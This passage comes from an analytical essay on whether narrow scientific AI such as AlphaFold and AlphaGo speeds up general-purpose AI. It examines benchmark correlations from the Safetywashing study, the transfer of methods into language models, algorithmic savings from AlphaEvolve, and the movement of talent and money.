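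Both judgements are reasonable, but they depend on the size of the effect and on what would have happened otherwise, and a tick-box records neither. Hendrycks and Mazeika also helped write the adventure-game paper, so they were assessing their own work. A biologist filling in the sheet for a new protein model would have the same incentive to be lenient, and would probably know less about which techniques language-model developers could use.

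### Why climate modelling does not count

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. They say "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, which proves that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. They exclude specialised abilities for particular applications, such as climate modelling. Predicting protein structures is a similar application, so this exclusion seems to imply, without any measurement, that AlphaFold doesn't add to general capabilities.

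The exclusion makes sense because gains in general capabilities carry over to specific applications much more than the reverse. Better reasoning will make a model more useful in many applications, including climate science, but better rainfall forecasting will not make it better at writing software.

A measure of general capabilities can exclude a specialised ability such as climate modelling, but it should still consider the methods that produced it. If a climate team improves its forecasts by adding satellite measurements, the gain stays within climate science. If the team invents a faster way to train neural networks, language-model developers can use it too. Research on climate modelling can therefore add a lot to general capabilities, even though the ability itself is specialised.

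A task's subject is also a poor guide to whether the task measures general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest using ImageNet accuracy and Atari scores as indicators of general capabilities, although sorting photographs and playing video games are both narrow tasks. These scores are useful indicators only if models or methods that achieve high scores also tend to do well on other tasks. Whether the same is true of protein prediction is an empirical question.

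### Finding a common factor in many tests

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure how closely scores on any benchmark track general capability. They wanted to know whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from it. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with a table of scores that had one row per model and one column per benchmark. The main analysis covered 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including tests of logic, common sense, school mathematics and medical knowledge. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores were more spread out.

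Next they applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is

scoreᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.

A small Qwen model scored −7.56 on this scale, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. This single score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance in the chat models' results and, in a separate analysis, 78.3 per cent of the variance in the results of 27 base models, which have not been trained to hold conversations.

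These percentages reflect how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. If every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would capture a share of

(1 + (b − 1) × r) / b.

The average correlation between the benchmarks for chat models was 0.675. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or about 70 per cent, which is very close to the actual figure. The common factor thus summarizes the tendency of models good at one test to be good at the others, but it doesn't show that they all rely on a single underlying mechanism.

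Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.815 with each other. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, had weak or moderate negative correlations with general capability, between −0.28 and −0.43.

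The result closest to protein science comes from a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Ren and colleagues scored the test so that more hazardous knowledge counted as less safety, and found a correlation of −0.875 between that score and general capability. The models' hazardous biological knowledge therefore rose almost in step with their general capability. However, the test measures what a language model knows about biology, and a model could answer its questions correctly without being able to predict a protein's structure.

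How researchers measure a skill can change whether an advance in it seems to add to general capabilities. For example, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration had a correlation of 0.20 with language models' accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 because it also measures accuracy. Protein benchmarks could differ in the same way. Written questions about proteins test reading and reasoning, which general models are good at, while predicting atomic coordinates depends much more on specialised knowledge.

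### The scales in use in 2026

Those figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, and current models are far more capable. Several of the 12 benchmarks are also now too easy to distinguish the best models. If every model answers nearly every question correctly, the differences between scores are mostly noise.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model, so models from different years can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Such a scale can also roughly express a capabilities externality as time. For example, if the top score rose by 14 points a year, one point would equal about 26 days of progress (365 / 14).

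Perplexity is an alternative that needs no exam questions. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N), with n = N.

A lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

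Perplexity does not cover everything that makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make it much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. If companies agreed to a limit on perplexity, they could get around it by relying more on reinforcement learning.

Researchers running an experiment have less reason to game perplexity than parties to a binding agreement, because they have no limit to evade. Perplexity can also detect improvements too small to change how many exam questions a model gets right. Its more important weakness is that it doesn't capture every kind of improvement. If an advance in protein design produced a better method of reinforcement learning, perplexity could miss most of the effect, so an experiment should also test models on practical tasks.

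AlphaFold cannot be scored meaningfully on either scale because it does not answer questions or predict text. The scales can only measure how a general model's score changes when someone adds something derived from AlphaFold.

### Five models and a protein task

Suppose we score five general models, A to E, on a set of general tests and a protein test. The numbers below are invented. The last column is the square of d, the difference between a model's two ranks.

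| Model | General score | General rank | Protein score | Protein rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.1 | 2 | 66 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | 48 | 3 | 0 |
| D | −2.0 | 4 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −6.8 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With n models and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

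This correlation is high, but five models are too few to be sure of it. Eight of the 120 ways to order five models would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high about 7 per cent of the time.

Now add a specialist, F, that comes first on the protein test and last on the general tests. Model B drops to second on proteins, A to third, C to fourth, E to fifth and D to sixth. The squared differences now add up to 34, and the correlation falls to

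ρ = 1 − (6 × 34) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.03.

The correlation depends on which systems are in the sample. Adding one specialized system such as AlphaFold is enough to hide a strong relationship among the five general models, even though nothing about those models has changed. Ren and colleagues' method is therefore best suited to comparing tasks across models of a similar kind.

Even the original correlation of 0.8 does not show that protein research makes AI more general. The formula gives the same answer if the two rankings are swapped, so it cannot distinguish cause from effect. That requires looking at why the models differ. Among Ren and colleagues' base models, capabilities scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the amount of computation used in training. The natural explanation is that companies trained larger models on more data, and these models improved at almost everything. If the five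 imaginary models differ for the same reason, the correlation shows that general progress improves performance on the protein task, but gives no reason to think that better protein prediction would improve performance on anything else.

A low correlation would not rule out an externality either. A team working on a protein task could invent a training method that improves every kind of model, even if performance on that task is uncorrelated with general ability across existing models.

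### An experiment that would test for an externality

To test whether an advance adds to general capabilities, researchers would have to put part of it, such as a dataset or a method, into a general model and measure the effect on other tasks.

To test the effect of data, researchers could train three versions of a small language model with the same design and the same amount of computation. The first would train on ordinary text. In the second, protein sequences and structures, written as text, would replace 2 per cent of the training material. The third would use the same protein data with the amino acids in random order. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether real biological patterns improve the model's performance outside biology. Comparing both with the first would show how much having less ordinary text reduces that performance.

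To test a method such as AlphaFold 2's training on its own confident predictions, two versions of a model would be enough, one with the method and one without. The computation used to generate the extra predictions would have to count towards the first version's total, or that version would have an unfair advantage.

In either case, the estimated externality is

average general score with the addition − average general score without it.

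The general score must leave out biology, because otherwise protein data could raise it just by making the model better at proteins. The researchers should also train each version several times from different random starting points, because identical recipes produce slightly different models. If repeated runs of one recipe typically differ by 0.6 points, a gap of 0.5 points between single runs of two recipes is weak evidence that the recipes differ in quality.

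The experiment should cover models of several sizes. A technique that helps a small model may add nothing to a large one that has already learned the same thing from more data, and the largest models matter most for general AI risk.

Training on protein data may add to a model's general capabilities, since Bengio and colleagues point out that training on many fields helps models reason across them. But proteins would be one field among a great many, and their sequences have little in common with legal arguments or computer programs. A new method seems more likely to have a large effect, because a better way of learning could apply to all the data.

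A negative result would be evidence against the technique only in the form tested, since somebody might later adapt it successfully. A positive result would show that the technique helps general models, but not how much sooner they improved because of the protein research, since another team might have discovered the same technique a month later. The experiment would also miss effects outside the model, such as investment attracted by a scientific success.

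### Does every useful advance have an externality?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for work without capabilities externalities. Customers will pay more for AI that is reliable, honest and easy to direct, and the extra revenue can fund more capable models. On this view, almost any useful advance has a capabilities externality. AlphaFold has one because it made AI more valuable to biologists.

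The disagreement is partly about the word "capability". *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes between what a system can do and how well people can get it to do what they want. Safety research improves capability in the second sense almost by definition, since its purpose is to stop AI from doing things people don't want. It need not improve capability in the first sense. For example, adversarial training makes a model more secure and potentially more valuable to a bank, but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

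Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with what systems can do, so by their standard some advances do not add to general capabilities. The commercial effect is still real, but it works through money, so measuring it requires evidence about investment rather than a comparison of two models. Using one word for both effects can lead readers to mistake a small but certain commercial benefit for proof that a protein model made chatbots more intelligent.

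The size of an advance's contribution to general capabilities also matters. Paul Christiano helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Critics blame the technique for making chatbots commercially attractive. Christiano argues that other developers would have used it anyway, and that the progress safety research makes on capabilities by accident is generally a small part of the total. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes this argument and rejects it. The essay argues that the downsides of advancing capabilities are much greater than they may appear, even when others would soon do the same work, and that a merely plausible case for advancing them is not enough.

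Rough numbers help to show what is at stake. Suppose a technique from protein research let developers train a general model with a tenth less computation. That is an efficiency gain of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. At the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite, it is worth

ln(1.11) / ln(3) ≈ 0.095 years,

or about five weeks of ordinary progress. If another team would have found the technique six months later, general AI would be about five weeks ahead during those six months and would then lose most of its lead. Christiano's point about what others would have done makes the effect smaller and shorter, but does not reduce it to zero.

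A ratio of safety to capabilities deals badly with small externalities. Imagine one project that reduces risk by 1 unit with no externality, and another that reduces it by 20 units but speeds up general AI by one week. The first has an infinite ratio, yet most people would prefer the second. It makes more sense to subtract:

net benefit = B − k × C,

where B is the direct reduction in risk, C is the speed-up in weeks, and k is the added risk from each week. The second project is better whenever k is below 19. People who think that society badly needs more time to prepare will choose a high k, and those who think an extra week changes little will choose a low one.

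Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice, to avoid externalities altogether, has a practical advantage over this formula, which requires researchers to estimate C for their own projects and so gives them an incentive to guess low. The two approaches can lead to very different decisions about chatbot research, because much of that work directly improves general models. The decisions would differ less for AlphaFold, because its developers were trying to improve a model of proteins, and any large value of C would have to come from a reusable method or from the people and money involved.

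## Whether methods from narrow science move into general AI

Method transfer happens when developers of general-purpose AI reuse an architecture, algorithm or training technique that somebody created for a narrow problem. Through it, a harmless system could help to produce a dangerous one. The claim that a particular advance has sped up general AI in this way rests on four premises:

1. The advance contains a new method, beyond new data or a skilful use of known techniques.
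2. The method works outside its original field.
3. Developers of general-purpose AI adopt it.
4. They would not soon have found it without the narrow project.

The fourth is the hardest to check because it concerns what would have happened if history had gone differently. The other three can be traced because researchers usually cite the work they build on.

### What AlphaFold borrowed and what it invented

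Much of AlphaFold came from general machine learning. Jumper and colleagues adapted attention to proteins after it had succeeded in language processing. Attention weighs how much each part of a network's input matters to every other part. They also hid random entries in the sequence alignment and trained the network to restore them, much as Google's language model BERT learned to fill in missing words. For AlphaFold 3, Abramson and colleagues say they used a "relatively standard diffusion approach".

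| Part of AlphaFold | Origin | Use outside biology |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Language processing | Widespread before AlphaFold |
| Restoring hidden parts of the input | BERT | Widespread before AlphaFold |
| Diffusion (AlphaFold 3) | Image generation | Widespread before AlphaFold 3 |
| Recycling | Related to methods in computer vision | Looped language models, which have an older source |
| Training on its own predictions | Similar to a method for classifying images | Common, but with an older source |
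| Triangle updates | Largely new | Clustering problems |
| Geometry-aware attention | New | Robot control |

Recycling and self-training have counterparts in today's language models, but these did not come from biology. A looped language model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times, much as AlphaFold recycles a predicted structure. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) traces looping to the Universal Transformer of 2018, two years before AlphaFold 2. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes it as a third way to scale up language models, besides adding parameters and training text. Training a looped model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size, according to a finding cited in *Solve the Loop* (2026).

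AlphaFold 2 and some language models were both trained on model output, but AlphaFold deserves little credit for the method's use in chatbots. Jumper and colleagues used an earlier network's predictions for 75 per cent of the final network's training examples. They cropped the proteins and thinned out the alignments so that the new network could not easily reproduce the old answers. They compare this to "noisy student" training, an existing method for classifying photographs, so language-model developers did not need a protein project to discover the idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its R1 model to train smaller models.

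AlphaFold 2's geometry-aware attention, which its designers call invariant point attention, really was new. Each amino acid has a position t and an orientation R. The network places a few points around each one and compares their distances in shared space. For a point p belonging to amino acid i and a point q belonging to amino acid j, the squared distance is

|(Rᵢp + tᵢ) − (Rⱼq + tⱼ)|².

Rotating or moving the whole protein does not change this number, so the network does not have to learn that a rotated protein is the same protein.

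The same property is useful in robotics. *ActionFlow* (Funk, Urain and colleagues, 2024) gives a position and orientation to each thing a robot observes and to each movement it might make. To hang up a mug, for example, the robot needs to attend first to where its gripper is relative to the mug, then to where the mug is relative to the hanger. The system worked in simulation and on real robots, and the built-in geometry helped it learn from fewer demonstrations. This satisfies the second premise, but a program for handling objects is still narrow.

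Triangle updates have also left biology. Irmai, Naumann and Andres (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks with Triangle-Based Messages for the Multicut Problem*, study how to divide a network of points into clusters while cutting the cheapest set of links. If x is 1 for a cut link and 0 for an intact one, every triangle of points must satisfy

x(A, C) ≤ x(A, B) + x(B, C).

This has the same form as the rule for distances in a protein. The model has only about 404,000 parameters, yet it found better solutions than the leading approximate solvers on problems with up to 200 points. The paper cites AlphaFold 2 as an earlier use of the idea, though its own version works differently.

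AlphaFold 2 uses triangle operations because the distances between any three amino acids must be able to form a triangle. These operations would be of little use in a chatbot, because words in a sentence obey no comparable rule and the computation grows with the cube of the input's length. A protein of 300 amino acids involves about 300³, or 27 million, combinations of three, while a document of 100,000 words would involve 10¹⁵.

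Protein researchers are themselves replacing some of these inventions. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 was only a little less accurate with a much simpler structure module, so they dropped the special geometry from AlphaFold 3. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues then removed one of AlphaFold 3's two kinds of triangle update in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025). Their model kept its accuracy, took 34 per cent less compute to train and ran up to four times faster on long sequences.

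*SimpleFold* (2025) goes further, using only general-purpose transformer blocks and no triangle updates. It achieves competitive accuracy with 3 billion parameters, compared with AlphaFold 2's 93 million. Its training data included about 9 million structures predicted by earlier models, so the simple design still depended on specialised work. Overall, far more methods have moved from general AI into protein science than in the other direction.

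### Two methods that passed through science

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a better example of transfer towards general AI. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, wanted to propose varied batches of promising candidates, such as new molecules for a laboratory to test. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the single option with the highest reward R. A GFlowNet instead aims to produce each option x with probability

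P(x) = R(x) / (sum of the rewards of all options).

If three molecules have rewards of 10, 9 and 1, a pure maximiser always proposes the first. A GFlowNet proposes them 50, 45 and 5 per cent of the time, so the laboratory can also test the second, which may turn out better than its reward suggested.

*FlowRL* (2025) applied the same principle to reasoning in language models, where the options are different ways of solving a problem. *GFlowRL* (2026) simplified the method and trained models with up to 235 billion parameters. A version with 14 billion parameters reached a rating of 2048 in competitive programming, within 25 points of OpenAI's o3-mini, so the method works well outside chemistry. The leading developers keep many of their training methods secret, so it is harder to tell whether they have adopted this one. OpenAI had already reached a similar rating, so the method was not necessary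 for that level of ability.

GFlowNets also came from machine-learning researchers who were trying to solve a general problem and used molecules as an example, so the method's spread is less surprising than if biologists had built it for molecules alone.

Evo 2, the DNA model, uses an architecture descended from Hyena, an alternative to attention that researchers first tested on ordinary text. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reports that Hyena matched a GPT-style model with 20 per cent less computation. Evo 2 then showed that a later version, StripedHyena 2, works at large scale and on inputs a million DNA letters long. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (2025) predicts new uses for this architecture, which is good at modelling text one character at a time. The original idea came from outside biology, but the large test in biology could make language-model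 developers more willing to try it.

### From Go to reasoning models

AlphaGo is the most important example supporting the view that narrow systems speed up general AI. One of its networks suggested plausible moves, another estimated which player was winning, and a tree search used both to look ahead. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned without human games. It used search to improve on its network's first choice of move, trained the network to make the improved choice without search, and repeated the process.

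Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and learning methods to prove mathematical statements. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, so proving a theorem resembles a game with fixed rules. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis also writes that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he doesn't specify which. He is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in presenting his company's work as a single line of progress.

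DeepSeek has published much more detail. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that learned to reason through trial and error on problems with checkable answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program marked them. The training method then compared each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, although it saw no worked solutions during this stage.

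This resembles AlphaGo's self-improvement because the reward depends on the result, not on how closely the model imitates people. The other main parts of the method did not carry over. The model has no opponent, so it does not learn through self-play in the original sense. It has also already been trained on a huge amount of human writing, whereas AlphaZero started from random play.

According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, DeepSeek also tried tree search and abandoned it for two reasons. Text offers exponentially more possible continuations than chess, and limiting the number explored could leave the model stuck with mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a network to judge partial answers, and AlphaZero needs such a network to keep improving.

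Search may still return to general AI. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses search in training but branches only once every 256 tokens (word fragments). A 16,384-token answer therefore has at most 64 branching points, which makes the search far smaller than one that branches at every token.

The fourth premise is doubtful for AlphaGo. DeepSeek's algorithm simplifies PPO, which OpenAI introduced in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Language-model developers therefore got reinforcement learning from a source other than AlphaGo. AlphaGo probably made them more confident that a system could surpass the human examples it learned from, but it is very hard to say how much sooner reasoning models appeared as a result.

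Methods from a narrow project are much more likely to transfer to general AI when the project's purpose is to develop methods. DeepMind built AlphaGo to test learning methods that it hoped to use elsewhere, whereas it built AlphaFold, also a narrow system, for the protein structures themselves.

### When the answer is a faster algorithm or a better chip

Solutions to some narrow problems are directly useful for building AI. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method uses 8 multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses 7. Applying his method twice reduces the number of multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices from 64 to 7 × 7 = 49.

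In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's methods to search for ways to multiply 4×4 matrices with fewer multiplications, treating the search as a single-player game. It reduced the number from 49 to 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1. In 2025 its successor AlphaEvolve found an algorithm with 48 that also works for ordinary numbers. Neither record makes chatbots much cheaper to train. Going from 49 to 48 saves 2 per cent of the multiplications, and extra additions and data movement can cancel out the gain.

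AlphaChip, another Google DeepMind system, arranges the parts of a computer chip, and Google has used its layouts in several generations of TPUs. Outside researchers dispute how much better these layouts are than those from existing tools. The improvements Google reports are in wiring length, and shorter wiring does not translate directly into faster training.

The savings from AlphaEvolve are easier to measure. In this system, Gemini writes many variations of a computer program, an automatic test scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide an important matrix calculation in Gemini into smaller pieces, which sped up the calculation by 23 per cent and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent increase in speed saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 per cent, of the time spent on the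 calculation, so the calculation must have taken up only around 5 per cent of training time. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling tasks, also found by AlphaEvolve, recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

If algorithms improve threefold each year, the 1 per cent saving is worth

ln(1 / 0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 0.009 years,

or a little over three days of progress. Recovering 0.7 per cent of computing resources is worth about two days, even if Google spends all of it on AI. One such discovery hardly matters, but twenty savings of 1 per cent would be worth more than two months.

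Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) suggests that these discoveries are becoming routine. Google regularly uses the system to help design its next TPUs, and has built one of AlphaEvolve's unusual circuit designs into the silicon. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a chip's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. A doubling at the frontier would equal over seven months of progress, but Klarna's model probably had more room for improvement than Google's. In July, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that any customer could use the system, so other AI developers can now look for similar improvements.

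However, AlphaEvolve uses a general-purpose model to write its programs, so it is not a domain-specific system. Its savings are mainly evidence that general AI can speed up its own development. AlphaTensor and AlphaChip are narrow systems, but the evidence that they have made general AI cheaper is weaker.

All three still show why an advance's output matters as much as its method. AlphaFold produces knowledge about proteins, so its methods can speed up general AI only if somebody finds another use for them. A better TPU speeds up AI development even if its designers used an old method that nobody ever reuses. In that case the argument doesn't need its first three premises and depends only on what would have happened otherwise.

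Some scientific models could fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how much of the benefit goes to AI developers compared with everyone else. A model that predicts the properties of new materials might lead to better batteries or to better chips. AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network for planning the flow of electricity through power grids, raising the share of problems for which it found a workable plan from 14 to over 88 per cent. That helps hospitals and households, but could also help supply data centres.

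### Training a general model on a single field

A company can also train a general-purpose model further on one field. The method is then already in a general model, but it is uncertain whether the gains carry over to other fields.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields, one improved and the other got worse. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it improved at programming but not at everything else. They also trained both models to imitate worked solutions, which made Gemma worse in every other field they tested.

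They explain the difference by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes strategies that succeed on the practice problems more common and suppresses others. Suppose that, on some new task, a model initially chooses strategy A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent, and that mathematics training favours A and B. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on the new task becomes

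(original share of strategies both favoured and suitable) / (original share of favoured strategies).

If only A suits the new task, the chance rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent, and if only C does, it falls from 20 per cent to zero. The same training can therefore improve performance on one task and worsen it on another, and its effects can differ between models with different starting habits.

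The researchers also compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which fits the theory. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's attempts at that question. Some of these were probably strategies the original model rarely used, rather than new ways to reason. A strategy it used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts with a probability of 0.95¹⁶, or 44 per cent.

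Other experiments found more carry-over, at least to mathematics. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics test whichever of four fields it trained on, but its performance on logic problems and puzzles improved mainly when it trained on those same kinds of problem. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a model to predict what code would do raised its mathematics scores by up to 5.33 points on average.

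*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, offers an explanation. Mathematics, science and computer code make up a large part of the text that language models first learn from, so later training mainly brings out knowledge they already have. Abstract logic is rarer in that text and carries over much less. This would explain why mathematics improved by a similar amount after training on any of the four fields.

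The positive results call for some caution because many come from small Qwen models. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found strong carry-over in Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but Cheng's results for Gemma suggest that other models may behave differently. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that small models trained on mathematics held steady or improved slightly in general reasoning and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found only limited gains outside mathematics. The largest commercial models might benefit more or less than the models in these studies.

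For AI safety, progress in mathematics by a general-purpose model should count as progress in general AI, even though mathematics is a single field. AlphaFold, by contrast, is a separate network, so training it does not change a chatbot.

### How much sooner general AI arrives

How much a method speeds up progress depends on how long others would have taken to make the same progress without it. Christiano argues that they would soon have done so, which suggests that most small contributions have little lasting effect. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that this argument underestimates both the chance that good ideas go unnoticed and the effect of finding them early.

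On the first point, the essay's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a language model write out its reasoning before answering. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for several years before it became widely known. Few researchers work at the frontier of machine learning, so even a simple idea can go unused for some time. This is a good reason not to assume that the fourth premise always fails. That reason is weaker than when the essay appeared in 2023, because far more people and money now go into finding such improvements.

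The essay's second point is that progress compounds. It imagines capabilities growing exponentially and argues that a small push early on can bring a dangerous system much closer. Commenters objected that exponential growth does not have this effect. If capability C grows at a constant rate k, so that dC/dt = kC, a method that multiplies it by 1 + g brings every later milestone forward by

ln(1 + g) / k.

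The lead lasts the same length of time whether the method arrives now or in ten years. In reply, the essay's defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. At 20 per cent growth a year, this becomes 2 × 1.2¹⁰, or about $12.4 billion, after ten years. But the rest of the industry's investment grows too, so the lead grows in dollars but not in time. An early discovery would matter more than a later one only if both attracted the same fixed sum, but most technical improvements save a percentage of whatever the developer spends.

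The essay's conclusion holds under faster growth. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, progress might follow dC/dt = kC², which rises towards infinity at a definite date. With T years left, multiplying capability by 1 + g brings that date forward by

T × g / (1 + g).

A 10 per cent improvement saves about 11 months if ten years remain, but only 33 days if one year remains. No real technology can grow to infinity, but the calculation shows that the case for worrying about early contributions depends on progress speeding up further progress.

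The essay also warns that small accelerations add up if every researcher dismisses their own. This is clearly true of separate contributions, since a hundred methods that each save three days together save almost ten months. It is less obvious when the contributions overlap. Suppose two teams discover the same technique in the same month, and a third would have found it a year later. Removing either team's work would not delay the technique, but removing both would delay it by a year. A scientist deciding whether to start one protein project should therefore consider what that project alone would change, while a government deciding whether to fund or restrict the whole field should consider the combined effect.

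A lead can also last beyond the date when somebody else would have found the method, because rivals who no longer need to search for it can work on something else. There is no clear case of a leading language model using a method invented for AlphaFold, so AlphaFold has little lead to preserve. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix calculation gave Google about three days, and Google's engineers might have found a similar improvement within months. The estimate could be badly wrong for AlphaGo. Bringing general AI forward by even one month would be about nine times the gain from AlphaEvolve's calculation, and the published record is not good enough to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

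## Whether narrow successes feed or replace the pursuit of general AI

Leading language models use little that AlphaFold's inventors created, but a scientific success can also affect general AI through money, careers and public opinion. People draw opposite conclusions about these effects. On one view, narrow successes feed the pursuit of general AI:

1. A success like AlphaFold attracts money, talented people and political goodwill to AI.
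2. Much of this support goes to developers of general-purpose AI, partly because the success makes their promise to cure disease more believable.
3. Those developers would have had noticeably less support without it.

On the other view, narrow successes can replace general AI:

1. Specialised systems can deliver the benefits people most want from AI, above all better medicine.
2. People who get these benefits from specialised systems have less reason to want general AI.
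3. Weaker demand leads companies and governments to slow its development or stop it.

### Where AlphaFold's people went

John Jumper, a chemist by training, led the AlphaFold team. He later moved to Google's work on AI coding tools, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, has also left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

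DeepMind dissolved the AlphaFold team after eight years, when the system had largely done its job and outside researchers were already extending the work, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*. Some team members left, and the company reassigned others. Finishing a narrow project can therefore free skilled people to work on general AI.

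But while the project lasted, those people worked on proteins. Suppose a protein team of 30 works for eight years, and 20 of its members then move to general AI. If all 30 would otherwise have built language models from the start, the project kept 240 person-years of work out of general AI. If they would otherwise have stayed in university chemistry departments, the project brought 20 researchers into general AI who would not have worked on it.

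AlphaFold probably brought some of its team into AI and drew others away from work on general AI. Jumper might never have joined an AI company without the protein problem, while some of his colleagues had come to DeepMind because it wanted to build general AI. The team was also only a few dozen people in an industry that employs many thousands, although a gifted research leader can matter more than those numbers suggest.

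### Where the money went

Much of the money most clearly attributable to AlphaFold went into drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind offshoot, raised $2.1 billion in 2026 to buy computing power, generate data and expand its drug programmes. Hassabis told Fortune that the company needs more computing power, though not as much as a laboratory building general AI.

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that the AI boom is drawing money away from biotechnology, whose share of funding is at a 20-year low. She puts private spending on the pursuit of superintelligence at a projected $540 billion for 2026, which is 75 times the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion. Javorsky is a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, where Aguirre also works.

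The comparison is rough. The $540 billion pays for data centres that also run chatbots and office software, and the institute is only one of many funders of cancer research. Higher interest rates have also hurt biotechnology companies. Investors who gave up on a data centre would not necessarily put the money into a cancer laboratory.

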